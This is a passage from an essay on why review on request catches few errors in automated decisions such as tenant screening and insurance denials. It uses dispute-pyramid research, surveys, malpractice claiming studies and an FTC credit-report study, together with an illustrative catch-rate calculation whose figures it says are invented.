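# Why appeals on request catch few AI errors: evidence from the study of disputes

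## How a wrong decision becomes a challenge, or does not

Review on request is the re-examination of a decision only when the affected person, or someone acting for them, asks for it. For example, a patient may appeal an insurer's refusal to pay, or a borrower may ask a human to reconsider a loan application that software turned down. Many laws give people a right to such review of automated decisions, many companies offer it, and both lawmakers and companies treat it as a safeguard against AI errors. Other checks happen without a request. Automatic review is required by a rule, and in a random audit someone examines a sample of decisions drawn by chance.

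Most people who receive an adverse decision do not ask for a review. An adverse decision is one that denies, removes or reduces something a person wanted or had, or that imposes a penalty. Sociologists of law, who have studied disputes for about half a century, find that most people who suffer a wrong never take it up with whoever caused it, often because they never see it as a wrong. If the same holds for automated decisions, a safeguard that depends on complaints will miss most of the errors it is meant to catch.

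### Two rejected tenants

In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts, with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent. The management company, Metropolitan, screened applicants with SafeRent, a product that combines credit data, bankruptcy records and eviction history into a single score. Louis scored 324 and needed 443, according to The Guardian's *She didn’t get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024). The 11-page screening report gave her score and the word "DECLINE" but did not explain how SafeRent had calculated the score.

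Louis did challenge the decision. According to the plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2022), from the lawsuit she later joined, she emailed Metropolitan at 10:17 a.m. on July 6. She offered references from two landlords and from employers to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years. Four minutes later, Metropolitan replied, "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome". She ended up in an apartment that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime.

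That same summer another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, failed a SafeRent screening at a complex in Canton, Massachusetts, under a different manager. She wrote an appeal letter on her own, explaining that she had been evicted because the landlord wanted the unit for a family member, and that she had more than 26 years of good history with another landlord. The appeal failed. A local housing group, City Life/Vida Urbana, then helped her draft a new one, and the manager eventually accepted her. Both women had long records as good tenants and failed the same company's screening, but Douglas seems to have succeeded because her manager considered appeals and she had help from an advocate who knew how to write one. These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, and both women are unusual in that they objected and then sued.

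No court ever ruled on whether the rejections were wrong. Bedayn (2024) reported in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* that SafeRent settled without admitting fault and maintained that its scores complied with the law. This difficulty affects the whole subject, because a decision is wrong only by some standard, whether the facts, the organisation's own rules or the law, and people can disagree about which one applies.

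Review on request can give one person a remedy, and it can detect errors for the system. The two cases show that these functions are separate. Douglas's appeal got her an apartment but did nothing for other voucher holders whom landlords were screening with the same score. SafeRent agreed to a five-year halt on scoring voucher holders only when it settled a class action on behalf of more than 400 tenants. The plaintiffs alleged a systematic error, which is one flaw in a rule, dataset or model that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. Here the alleged flaw was a score that relied on old debts and ignored the voucher. Granting one appeal against such an error corrects only that case unless somebody also checks whether the same error affected other decisions.

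Discussions of AI policy tend to focus on remedies for individuals. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed submissions from people and organisations on the Australian government's proposed AI ethics framework, which made "contestability", the ability to contest a decision, a core principle. The respondents disagreed about what contestability required but saw it as a way to protect individuals. A procedure can give tolerable protection to the people who use it and still be poor at detecting errors.

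### Naming, blaming, claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat gave the standard account of how people come to complain, or fail to, in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980). They argued that research on courts begins too late, because most potential cases have dropped out before any official sees them. Their account begins with the unperceived injury, a harm that someone has suffered without knowing it. For example, some people living downwind of a nuclear test site have cancer and do not know that they are ill.

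Naming is the step at which a person recognises the harm. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to accept trouble breathing after ten years as normal. Asbestosis became a disease people could claim for when the workers stopped accepting it. The next step is blaming, when the worker holds his employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible and believes that something might be done about the harm. He now has a grievance rather than a general complaint. Claiming means taking the grievance to that party and asking for a remedy. If the party refuses, offers less, or delays in a way he takes as refusal, there is a dispute, and a few disputes go on to a court or tribunal. Scholars draw the result as a dispute pyramid, with many harms at the base, fewer grievances above them, fewer claims above those, and very few formal proceedings at the top.

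Felstiner and his co-authors call these stages subjective because a person can pass from one to the next without doing anything an observer could see. For example, someone might decide after talking to a lawyer that the other side acted in bad faith, which changes the dispute without the other side knowing. The stages are also unstable because feelings can change repeatedly. People revise their view of what happened as opponents, friends and officials react to it, and past disputes affect how they see new ones. All this makes the early stages hard to study. Files leave out people who let the matter drop before making a claim, and a researcher who asks shipyard workers about their breathing may create the awareness the question was meant to measure.

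Whether people challenge a decision depends partly on whom they blame. Those who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to complain about it if they do. Louis told The Guardian that she knew her credit wasn't good. An applicant with bad credit who is told that her score is too low can easily conclude that the fault is hers, and she needs some confidence to doubt that.

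Other people matter just as much. After a woman described on Chicago television how she had won damages from the police over a strip search during a traffic stop, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. Lawyers can discourage a challenge or encourage one. A study of consumer cases cited by Felstiner and colleagues found lawyers talking clients out of their grievances by persuading them that the matter was trivial or not worth pursuing. Louis at first felt betrayed by her rejection, Shelterforce (2025) reports, because the complex's manager had told her that her credit would not be a problem. Metropolitan had named the score in its email from the start, but she needed someone to explain what that meant. Months later a legal-aid lawyer told her that the rejection was based on an algorithm and was not a personal decision, then put her in touch with a firm that was gathering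 tenants to sue.

Even a person with a clear grievance has to decide whether claiming is worth the trouble. The public-policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in their book *Administrative Burden* (2018), give a vocabulary for this. Administrative burden is what it costs a person to learn about, comply with and endure an official procedure, and it comes in three kinds:

- Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a procedure exists, whether it applies and how to use it. American law entitles rejected tenants to a copy of their screening report and a chance to dispute errors in it, but tenants and landlords often do not know this, according to Shelterforce.
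- Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and waiting. A screening company has 30 days to respond to a dispute, The Markup notes, and by then the landlord may have given the apartment to someone else.
- Psychological costs are the stress, stigma and sense of powerlessness. "There is no beating the system," Louis told Bedayn.

An organisation may even rely on the difficulty of appealing to keep appeals rare. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on a system that the insurer Cigna used to reject medical claims in bulk, mostly for tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed over a $350 blood test. Cigna rejected his appeal, but he took it to an independent reviewer and won, seven months after the test. Patients without his training would have found this harder, and many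 would sensibly have paid the $350.

The early stages led Felstiner, Abel and Sarat to suspect that some court reforms favor the better-off. Waiving court fees and setting up small claims courts help people at the last step. If the people who reach that step are the better-off, such reforms give a further advantage to those who already had one. The article provides a framework with scattered evidence, and they assert more than they demonstrate about where people drop out. Still, their framework makes clear that a better appeal form can help with claiming but may not affect naming and blaming.

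### What automation changes

Louis at least received an email, but a job applicant may never learn that there was a decision. Workday, a large personnel-software company, offers employers features that compare a résumé with a job posting, measure how well an application fits, and show recruiters past applicants. If the software fails to show someone to a recruiter, that person loses a chance without receiving a rejection or any other sign that it happened.

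Proving that software played a part is hard even for people who suspect it. More than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination action against Workday, and in November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the group. Members must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A person with only a rejection letter would struggle to show which side is right.

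Sometimes the decision looks like human work. Van Terheyden's denial letter had a Cigna doctor's signature. ProPublica found that an algorithm flagged mismatches between diagnoses and approved tests, and doctors signed off the denials in batches. Over two months, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The algorithm used a fixed list of approved pairings, not machine learning, and Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". A patient who believes that a doctor has read the file has one more reason to accept the denial. The practice has probably not become rarer. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, and notes that insurers use trade-secret claims to shield such algorithms from scrutiny.

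Automation also leaves people without similar cases to compare with their own. People often discover that something is wrong by comparing notes with a colleague or neighbour, but Louis knew only her own score. The lawsuit's main claim was that Black and Hispanic voucher holders scored lower as a group, and no applicant can see that pattern in her own rejection. Asking the landlord would not have helped much either. The staff of one property that used SafeRent wrote of their rejected applicants, "We do not know why they were denied".

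It can also be unclear whom to blame. Metropolitan told Louis that it could not override the screening. SafeRent told the court that it was not a landlord and had no authority to make housing decisions. Yet, as The Guardian pointed out, the screening report indicated that Metropolitan had set the minimum score itself. Only SafeRent knew how its product calculated Louis's score. Workday similarly describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

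Courts have found it hard to say whose decision a rejection is. In Louis's case, the judge held in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023) that SafeRent could be liable because, on the facts alleged, it "effectively controls" who gets approved. Six days earlier, after a full trial about a different product of the same company, a federal court in Connecticut had found that the plaintiffs had not proved that the company made housing unavailable. The facts differed, and Kelley, ruling before trial, had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true. But if judges need a trial to work out whose decision it was, rejected tenants will often give up on the question.

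Some survey evidence points in the opposite direction. RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* found little sign that people would be discouraged from holding someone accountable for an algorithm's decision. Respondents were slightly more likely to turn to legal processes when an algorithm had made the problematic decision than when a human had. This suggests that automation does not by itself make people less willing to challenge a decision. But respondents were told that something had gone wrong and that an algorithm was involved, which real applicants often don't know. The survey also recorded only what people said they would do, and suing takes much more effort than answering a question about it.

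Explaining the software better may not increase blame either. In a study of algorithmic harm by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), whether an AI system was explainable made no difference to how much people blamed the system, its developers or its users.

At the last step, the available channel may not fit the complaint. Metropolitan's email invited Louis to contact the screening company if she believed that information in the report was incorrect. That procedure suits a tenant whom the software has confused with someone of the same name. Louis was disputing how the score treated her debts and what it left out, not the debts themselves, and a procedure for correcting data does not address a flaw in the model. People in that position may well do something other than claim. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) observe that people acting on their own respond to algorithmic harms in many different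 ways. One is to look for another apartment, which does not show up in any record of complaints.

### The catch rate

The number that matters most for oversight is the catch rate, the share of wrong adverse decisions that somebody corrects because someone challenged them. It is a product of conditional probabilities:

Catch rate = P(notice) × P(naming | notice) × P(blaming | naming) × P(claiming | blaming) × P(correction | claiming)

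The vertical bar means "given", so P(claiming | blaming) is the share of people holding someone responsible who go on to ask for a remedy. "Notice" means learning that there was a decision at all. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Stage | Share who get through | Remaining out of 1,000 wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.6 | 600 |
| Naming | 0.5 | 300 |
| Blaming | 0.6 | 180 |
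| Claiming | 0.3 | 54 |
| Correction | 0.7 | 38 |

The catch rate is 3.8%. Each of the five shares is plausible, and the reviewers in this example are fairly good, correcting seven in ten of the wrong decisions that reach them. The rate is low because the shares multiply. Claiming has the lowest share, so raising it offers the largest gain. If everyone who blames also claimed, the catch rate would more than triple, to 12.6%. If the reviewers also corrected every wrong decision that reached them, it would reach 18%, because 820 of the 1,000 people never held anyone responsible. To catch half of the errors with five equal shares, each share would have to be about 87%.

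Real people would not behave so neatly. Some blame someone before they work out the harm, and some, like Douglas, claim twice. Challenged decisions also differ from unchallenged ones, which creates a selection effect. People who claim today may have the clearest cases or the most help, so the 0.7 at the end might not hold if a reform brought in everyone else.

Organisations rarely know their catch rate, because they would need to know how many decisions were wrong, including the ones nobody questioned. They usually have the appeal rate, which is the share of adverse decisions that people formally challenge, and the reversal rate, which is the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change in whole or part in the challenger's favour. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company issues 10,000 adverse decisions, receives 154 appeals and reverses 38 of them, all rightly. Its appeal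 rate is 1.5% and its reversal rate about 25%. Those two rates would be the same whether 1,000 of the decisions were wrong, in which case the company caught 3.8% of its errors, or only 100 were, in which case it caught 38%.

A low catch rate is strong evidence against review on request as a remedy, but weaker evidence against it as a way to detect errors. Suppose a systematic error affects 50 people, each with the 5.4% chance of claiming that the table implies. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them claims is 94%. The best reason to think that appeals do more than their numbers suggest is that one good complaint can expose a flaw that affects everybody. But this requires that the people affected don't share the circumstances that keep people from complaining, which is doubtful for voucher holders rushing to find a home. It also requires someone to read the complaint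 as evidence about the system. Metropolitan took four minutes to dismiss Louis's email, which contained much of what her lawyers later argued, that her many years of paying rent should count for something.

### Errors that nobody appeals

Every figure so far concerns adverse decisions, but software also errs in people's favour. It passes a tenant who should have failed, or approves a payment that the policy excludes, and the person who gains has no reason to report the error. If a screening score wrongly rejects 500 applicants and wrongly accepts 500, appeals that correct every wrongful rejection still leave half of the errors in place.

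Appeals also give an organisation a one-sided picture of its errors. Only rejected people complain, so a company can reduce complaints by approving more people without becoming more accurate. Companies do look for wrong approvals that cost them money, and a landlord will soon notice unpaid rent, but they find these errors through their own checks rather than through appeals.

Often a favourable error harms a third party, such as the applicant who would otherwise have had the apartment. That person seldom finds out, and many procedures are open only to the person the decision is about. American federal courts similarly require a plaintiff to have a "personal stake" in the outcome, and a general objection to how a system works is not enough. SafeRent argued that this rule barred the Community Action Agency of Somerville, a nonprofit that helps voucher holders find homes and had sued alongside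 Louis and Douglas. Kelley let the agency stay in the case because it alleged a concrete injury of its own, which was that its staff were spending extra time and money placing clients whom landlords had turned away.

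## What surveys and interviews find about people with grievances

When people are asked whether they complain, the answers are more encouraging than the invented figures above. In January 1980 interviewers telephoned 5,147 American households for a survey that Miller and Sarat analysed in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981). Most people with a substantial grievance said they had taken it up with the other side.

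The interviewers called about 1,000 randomly selected households in each of five federal court districts. They asked about 33 types of problem from the past three years, including accidents, faulty goods, debts, discrimination, and trouble with landlords or government benefits. One person answered for everyone in the household. Miller and Sarat wanted mid-sized problems, so they generally left out anything worth less than $1,000, but kept serious problems with no dollar value, such as child custody.

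Miller and Sarat used "grievance", "claim" and "dispute" in much the same sense as Felstiner and his co-authors, so every grievance in the survey had already passed through naming and blaming. They acknowledged that they could not separate these two steps by asking people about the past. They counted a claim as a dispute even if the other side met it after some difficulty.

About 42% of households reported at least one grievance. The next table shows the dispute pyramid for all grievances combined and for the three types that Miller and Sarat singled out as unusual.

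| Out of 1,000 grievances | All types | Injury or damage | Discrimination | After a divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Lawyer used | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filing | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Apart from discrimination grievances, the claiming rate varied little, from 80% for problems with real property to 95% for debts. It was 85% for grievances about government benefits and services, the closest the survey came to appeals against official decisions. This is evidence against the idea that people simply accept whatever an office decides, although even a phone call could count as a claim.

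Claims also often succeeded. Miller (1983), in *Erratum for "Grievances, Claims, and Disputes"*, reported that 55% of claimants got everything they asked for, 13% got part of it and 32% got nothing. The original article had put full successes at 34% because a programming error swapped full and partial recoveries in injury cases. These figures do not show how people who kept quiet would have fared if they had claimed, because, as Miller and Sarat noted, people may claim because they are confident that they are in the right.

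Injury claims show how much a routine procedure can help. Most people with injury grievances made a claim, and three-quarters of those claims met no resistance. Miller and Sarat attribute the lack of resistance to insurance companies' standard procedures for paying such claims.

### Discrimination, counted twice

Discrimination was the main exception. About 14% of households reported a discrimination grievance, but only 29% of those grievances led to a claim, and 58% of the claims produced nothing. Miller and Sarat offered several explanations. Someone who needs a job may prefer to keep looking rather than fight for a place with an employer who didn't want them. People who complain risk a reputation as troublemakers, and many are unsure whether the law covers what happened to them. A lack of places to complain did not seem to be the reason, since all five areas had agencies that handled discrimination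 complaints cheaply, though other research had found such agencies ineffective.

The lawsuits against SafeRent and Workday both allege discrimination, so it matters whether this exception is real. Kritzer, Vidmar and Bogart (1991), in *To Confront or Not to Confront*, went back to the same data and found that much of it came from the way Miller and Sarat had counted. In a consumer problem, any complaint counted as a claim, on the reasonable assumption that a customer who complains wants something done. In a discrimination problem, a complaint counted only if the person had gone to a government agency or had expressly asked for some action. When Kritzer and his co-authors counted every complaint, the rate for discrimination rose to 57%. (Under the strict rule they got 33% rather than 29%, and could not trace the difference because the original computer runs no longer existed.)

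That makes the gap much smaller but doesn't close it, since the next lowest rate was 80%. The looser count is clearly the fair one for comparing discrimination with faulty cars, but I would not discard the strict count so quickly when judging review on request.

When an organisation reviews decisions on request, a person who says only that a decision was unfair, without asking for a review, may not get one.

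Complaint rates also vary widely between kinds of discrimination. Counting every complaint, 72% of Americans with a grievance about education had complained, against 63% for jobs and 31% for housing. A 1988 survey in Ontario found the same order but lower rates, with 64% for education and 19% for housing. In Ontario's employment cases, 57% of people with a grievance about pay or working conditions complained, but only 29% of those who had lost a job or failed to get one did. Some of these groups are small (37 people for pay and conditions), but a smaller Australian survey suggested the same pattern.

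Kritzer and colleagues suggest an explanation from the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished leaving a bad situation ("exit") from speaking up about it ("voice"). Parents and pupils complain because changing schools is hard, whereas a rejected tenant can apply somewhere else and has no relationship with the landlord to repair. Fear of retaliation explains the figures less well, because people who still have the job have more to fear but complain more. Kritzer and colleagues had no data to test any of this. If the pattern holds, though, appeals are less likely to catch errors by screening software, because it rejects tenants and job applicants at the stage where people complained least.

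### How far the rate depends on the problem and the question

*The antecedents of disputes* (Kritzer, 2011), a later review of surveys from several countries, confirmed the importance of the type of problem and found it to be the best predictor of whether people make a claim. In Miller and Sarat's data, knowing people's demographic characteristics and resources reduced the error in predicting who would claim by only 2.5%. Adding the type of problem brought the reduction to 24%. The stakes also matter. In an American study of injuries, people who thought their injury extremely serious were six times as likely to act as those who thought it not at all serious.

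There is therefore no general claiming rate that applies to automated decisions. A patient facing a large hospital bill and an applicant for one of thirty similar jobs will differ in how likely they are to appeal, even if the same software rejected both.

A survey's wording can change the figures just as much. In 1990 the National Law Journal asked Americans what they had done about discrimination at work. Only 28% had complained to their employer, and Kritzer and colleagues estimate that at most 37% had complained to anyone, compared with 63% for work problems in the 1980 survey. The newspaper offered a fixed list of actions instead of asking generally about complaints. It also set no time limit, so about half of the problems were more than three years old, and people may have forgotten talking to a supervisor.

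A more serious difficulty is that some surveys leave out some of the people who did nothing. The legal scholar Hazel Genn found that only one person in twenty in England had done nothing about a legal problem. But Kritzer explains that she had excluded problems as trivial when people did nothing because the matter seemed unimportant or because they thought the other side was right. That makes sense in a study of unmet legal need, but it removes the most important cases for anyone interested in catching errors, because review on request will miss people who wrongly believe that a refusal was correct.

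### Two English surveys from 2023

Recent surveys also find that most people act on their problems but few challenge them formally. Between March and August 2023, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 10,324 adults in England and Wales for the Ministry of Justice. Ames, Gallop and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023 Summary report*, found that half had experienced at least one problem in the previous 18 months that the law might help to resolve. Of those people, 86% had done something about it and 8% had taken no action, but only 12% had used a formal process such as a court, an ombudsman or mediation.

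The 86% includes people whose only action was to read a leaflet, talk to a friend or give in. In a companion volume, *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023 Supplementary Findings Volume* (2024), about four in ten of the people who had neither found any information nor spoken to the other side said they had still done something to resolve the problem. For one in eight of those, this meant paying money they owed. Somebody who pays a mistaken bill without questioning it could therefore be counted as having taken action.

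The interviewers had deliberately called these "everyday problems", and only 11% of people said they would have described theirs as legal when it began. Those people were more likely to use a formal process (27%, against 12% overall). The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025) reports a similar link between seeing a problem as legal and getting help from a lawyer. This doesn't prove that seeing a problem as legal changes what people do about it. For instance, people were especially likely to see a relationship breakdown as legal, and a divorcing couple may need a court whatever they call their problem.

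The survey also has data on blaming, which are rare. When their problem started, 47% of people thought the other side was at fault, and 17% thought nobody was. Among people with debt problems, only 14% blamed the other side and 36% could not or would not answer, perhaps because it is hard to say who the other side is. Of the people who took no action, 23% did not know who was at fault, compared with 14% of everyone with a problem. This fits the idea that people need someone to blame before they act, but acting could also come first, since people who pursue a problem are likely to learn more about whose fault it was.

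Ames and colleagues report why people avoided courts and advisers, which is not quite the same as why they did nothing. One in seven of those who had not gone to court had considered it. Their most common reasons for not going were the price of a lawyer (29%), stress (28%) and court fees (25%). Among people who had never considered court, 35% saw no need, 28% thought the problem too trivial, and 9% did not know it was possible. A free and simple review would remove the first group's obstacles, but it would do much less for people who never thought they had anything to take to court.

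A second survey shows again how much the questions matter. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, ran it with the Law Society in late 2023. The Board's *Two in three people have legal problems* reports that 52% of people with a legal issue had received professional help, compared with about 37% in the ministry's survey. Both surveys covered the same population in the same year, but the Board asked about the past four years instead of 18 months, and its most common issues included wills and probate, for which people often hire a lawyer as a matter of course.

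### Why people stay silent

When researchers ask people why they did not complain, the same answers recur across the studies in Kritzer's review: nothing could be done, it wasn't worth the hassle, or they had already moved out or left the job. Some feared the consequences, and others did not know whom to complain to. Such short answers are hard to interpret. "Nothing could be done" might be a sound judgement about a hopeless procedure, or a guess by someone who never looked into it.

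Long interviews can reveal more than surveys. For *The Civil Rights Society* (1988), the political scientist Kristin Bumiller interviewed people who had experienced discrimination and had not pursued it. They knew that they had been treated unfairly and by whom, so they had already named the injury and blamed someone for it. Bumiller argued that anti-discrimination law requires people to come forward as victims, which can feel like a second injury. Her interviewees preferred to see themselves as people who had coped.

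Kritzer and colleagues thought such explanations were "probably overdrawn", because the silence they were meant to explain was less common than everyone had believed. This is a fair criticism of the scale of the claim, but it does not show that Bumiller was wrong about the people who did stay silent. However, a small set of interviews cannot establish how many others share their reasons.

In *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday studied a procedure much closer to review of automated decisions. In England, a homeless person who applies to the local council for housing and is refused can ask the council to review its decision. The request is free, and the refusal letter must mention this right. Most people who could ask do not, even though many still need somewhere to live. Cowan and Halliday interviewed applicants and observed how council officers made decisions.

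Some applicants did not know about the right to a review, despite the letter. Others knew but expected the council to stand by its own staff. Some believed the officer had simply applied the rules, so a second officer would reach the same answer. The application itself had worn many of them out, and some had found another place to stay.

A clearer letter might help the first group, and an independent reviewer might help the second. The belief that the rules had settled the matter is harder to change, and automation may well strengthen it. An applicant may find it easier to imagine that an officer misjudged her than that a score of 324 is a mistake.

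### People whom the surveys cannot count

Miller and Sarat found that 85% of people with a grievance against government made a claim, while Cowan and Halliday found that most applicants who were refused never asked for a review. The studies differ in country, period and procedure, and also in whom they started with. Cowan and Halliday started with people who had received an adverse decision, whereas Miller and Sarat started with people who told a telephone interviewer that they had a problem. An applicant who thought the council had applied its rules correctly might have told such an interviewer that she had no grievance. The survey would then have left her out instead of counting her as someone who failed to claim.

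Miller and Sarat acknowledged that one buyer of a defective product may consider it unacceptable while another writes it off as a bad purchase. By their definition, only the first has a grievance. They also discussed a criticism by Raymond Marks, who argued that people who never took a problem to a lawyer may not admit to having had it. If he is right, surveys disproportionately miss problems that nobody pursued, and so overstate the claiming rate.

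These surveys estimate P(claiming | blaming) in the earlier formula but provide little information about the steps before it. In the 1980 survey, 72% of people who blamed someone went on to claim. Using that figure in the invented example instead of 30%, with the other invented shares unchanged, raises the catch rate from 3.8% to about 9%. A procedure can therefore miss nine errors in ten even when a survey finds a high claiming rate, so treating the survey figure as a catch rate would greatly overstate the share of errors caught.

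Even the 72% may be too high for many automated decisions. It comes from problems worth roughly $1,000 or more in 1980, whereas most of the claims Cigna rejected in bulk were for a few hundred dollars in today's money. It also counts informal approaches that would not start a formal review.

However, nobody checked whether the grievances were justified, so the 72% rate includes both people who had been wronged and people who were mistaken. If people who had been wronged were more likely to claim, their rate would be above 72%. A survey can't settle this, because it records what people believed about a decision and not whether the decision was wrong.

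## Studies that identify the errors first and then count the complaints

To include the people whom surveys miss, some researchers draw a sample of cases, whether or not anyone complained. Independent reviewers decide which cases went wrong, and the researchers then check which of those errors led to a complaint. The sample includes people who noticed nothing, blamed themselves or gave up, so the share of errors that led to a complaint covers every step from noticing to claiming. Multiplying it by the share of those complaints that succeed gives a catch rate.

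### Hospital records in New York

The best-known work of this kind is the Harvard Medical Practice Study. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, used it to find out how often patients injured by negligent treatment in New York State made a malpractice claim. The team randomly sampled 31,429 patients who left 51 hospitals in 1984, and found the records of 30,195 on the first visit.

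The paper, which the Congressional Record (1995) reprinted in full during a Senate debate on liability law, describes three stages of review. Nurses and records administrators first checked each file for 18 warning signs. Two doctors then separately read each of the 7,817 files that had at least one. They judged whether treatment had at least partly caused an injury that lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled afterwards, and whether the care had fallen below the standard expected of an average practitioner. A finding counted only if their combined rating was at least "more likely than not". When they disagreed about an injury, a supervising doctor judged the case without seeing their answers. The doctors identified 1,133 injuries and attributed 280 of them, affecting about 1% of all patients, to negligence.

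The researchers then searched for the sampled patients in New York's database of malpractice claims, which insurers and hospitals must report to the state. By May 1989 the database held 67,900 entries, one for each doctor or hospital that a patient had claimed against. Software matched patients to entries by name, address and other details, allowing for misspellings. A lawyer, a health researcher and a physician-lawyer then checked whether each claim concerned the hospital stay under review. Ninety-eight of the sampled patients had made a claim, but only 47 had made one about that stay.

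Eight of the 280 negligently injured patients (2.9%) had made a claim. Some records in the sample represented more patients than others, so the weighted estimate for the whole state is 1.53%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.2%. Even at the top of that range, only about one in 30 negligently injured patients made a claim over the injury.

Comparing total claims with total injuries would have given a very different answer. Localio and colleagues estimated that the state had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. People commonly took this to mean that 13 or 14% of negligent injuries led to a claim, but 39 of the 47 claims matched no negligent injury. A company that divided its number of appeals by its estimated number of errors would make the same mistake.

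Some of those 39 claims may have been valid. Five alleged that a doctor had missed a diagnosis at an outpatient visit before the hospital stay, and the hospital's file might not show such a mistake. In ten others, the reviewers agreed that treatment had caused an injury but did not find negligence, although one of the two doctors did in six of those cases. The study went by majority, but one expert's opinion might be enough in court.

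A second team of doctors reread 318 of the records and found about as many negligent injuries, but not in all the same patients, so some of the 280 patients may have had nothing to claim for. Even if half of the 280 labels were wrong, and all eight claims belonged to the correct half, the rate would only double, to about 3%. Counting every case in which either doctor saw negligence gave a rate of 1.51%. The reviewers were also not completely blind to the claims, since evidence of legal action was one of the 18 warning signs, but that would tend to make the rate too high.

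Many of the unclaimed injuries were fairly minor, and a patient who recovers in a few months may sensibly decide not to claim. But Localio and colleagues estimated that about 5,400 patients a year suffered serious, disabling injuries from clearly negligent care and did not claim. That is more than the total number of claims, justified or not.

### Utah and Colorado

New York is a litigious state, and claims were surging in the mid-1980s. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated the New York study with 1992 records from those states, where doctors faced about half as many claims. It took claims data from insurers and counted any demand for compensation, even if the patient never went to court.

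| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records in the analysis | 30,121 | 14,700 |
| Negligent injuries | 280 | 161 |
| Negligent injuries that led to a claim | 8 | 4 |
| The same as a share | 1.5% (weighted) | 2.5% |
| Claims about the sampled hospital stays | 47 | 18 |
| Claims that matched no negligent injury | 39 | 14 |

All four justified claims came from Utah. None of the 109 negligently injured patients in Colorado had made a claim. With numbers this small, the difference between the states means little, but it seems very unlikely that the true rate in either is anywhere near half. Even among negligent injuries that caused significant or major disability, only 3.8% led to a claim.

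To find out who was missing, Studdert and colleagues compared the 109 Colorado patients with 256 people who had claimed over treatment in that state in the same year. The patients who did not claim were 60 years old on average, and the claimants were 41. Of those who did not claim, 58% were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, compared with 16% of claimants. They also lived in poorer areas, and 47% had only a minor disability, compared with 18% of claimants. After adjustment for the other factors, not claiming was still associated with being 75 or over, with being on Medicare or Medicaid (the scheme for people with low incomes), and with having a minor disability. The separate effect of income was uncertain.

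This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in age. Nobody had reviewed the claimants' records, and most claimants had probably not suffered a negligent injury. Studdert and colleagues expected this to make the two groups look more alike, but it could also make them look more different, because older patients suffer more injuries. Medicare patients made up 26% of the two-state sample, so one would expect their share to be smaller among claimants than among the negligently injured even if age had no effect on claiming. But their share of claimants was 16%, below even that 26%, which suggests that older patients do claim less.

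Studdert and colleagues favour an explanation that has more to do with lawyers than with patients. Few people bring a malpractice claim without a lawyer, and American lawyers usually take a share of the damages, which depend heavily on lost earnings. A retired patient has no earnings to lose, so a lawyer may not find her case worth taking, however bad her treatment was. But neither team interviewed the patients, and the records cannot show whether such a patient approached a lawyer or knew that her treatment had gone wrong.

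*Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* argues, using data from both studies, that claims carry information about negligence even though so many match no negligent injury. Patients who suffer a negligent injury are more than 20 times as likely to claim as patients who do not. In the raw New York counts, 8 of 280 negligently injured patients claimed (2.9%), compared with 39 of the other 29,841 (0.13%). The other patients still produce most of the claims because negligent injuries are so rare.

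Claims are useful for finding errors. About 1% of the New York records contained a negligent injury, compared with 17% of the records with a claim. But an inspector who read only the records with claims would have missed 272 of the 280 negligent injuries.

### Credit reports, with and without a guide

Credit reporting resembles decision-making by software more than hospital care does, because a score is calculated from a file of data and then used to make a decision. Disputing an error is also much easier than suing a doctor, and people can do it online. Congress ordered the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study the accuracy of credit reports, and the FTC helped people find the errors in theirs.

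The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) describes how 1,001 people, recruited by random invitation, reviewed their files from all three national credit agencies with a trained researcher. The researchers encouraged them to dispute any mistake that might affect their credit score. The company behind the widely used FICO score recalculated each participant's score as if every alleged error were real. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained the reports again to see what the agencies had changed, and the scores were adjusted to match.

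Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26%) disputed something and 206 (21%) got at least one change. The changes altered the scores of 129 people (13%) and moved 52 (5%) into a better risk category. Mithal, the FTC official who presented the study to the Senate, pointed out that the errors in these 52 people's reports had probably made borrowing more expensive for them.

This design is weaker than the medical one in that no independent reviewer decided who was right. The FTC treated an error as confirmed if a credit agency changed the report after a dispute. Credit agencies also delete entries they cannot verify, so some of the "errors" may have been accurate. Another 56 people disputed something and got no change, and some of them may have been right. In an FTC follow-up study, most people who had reported an unresolved error still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong. This does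 not prove that they were right, but it means the 21% is not a firm count of the people with errors.

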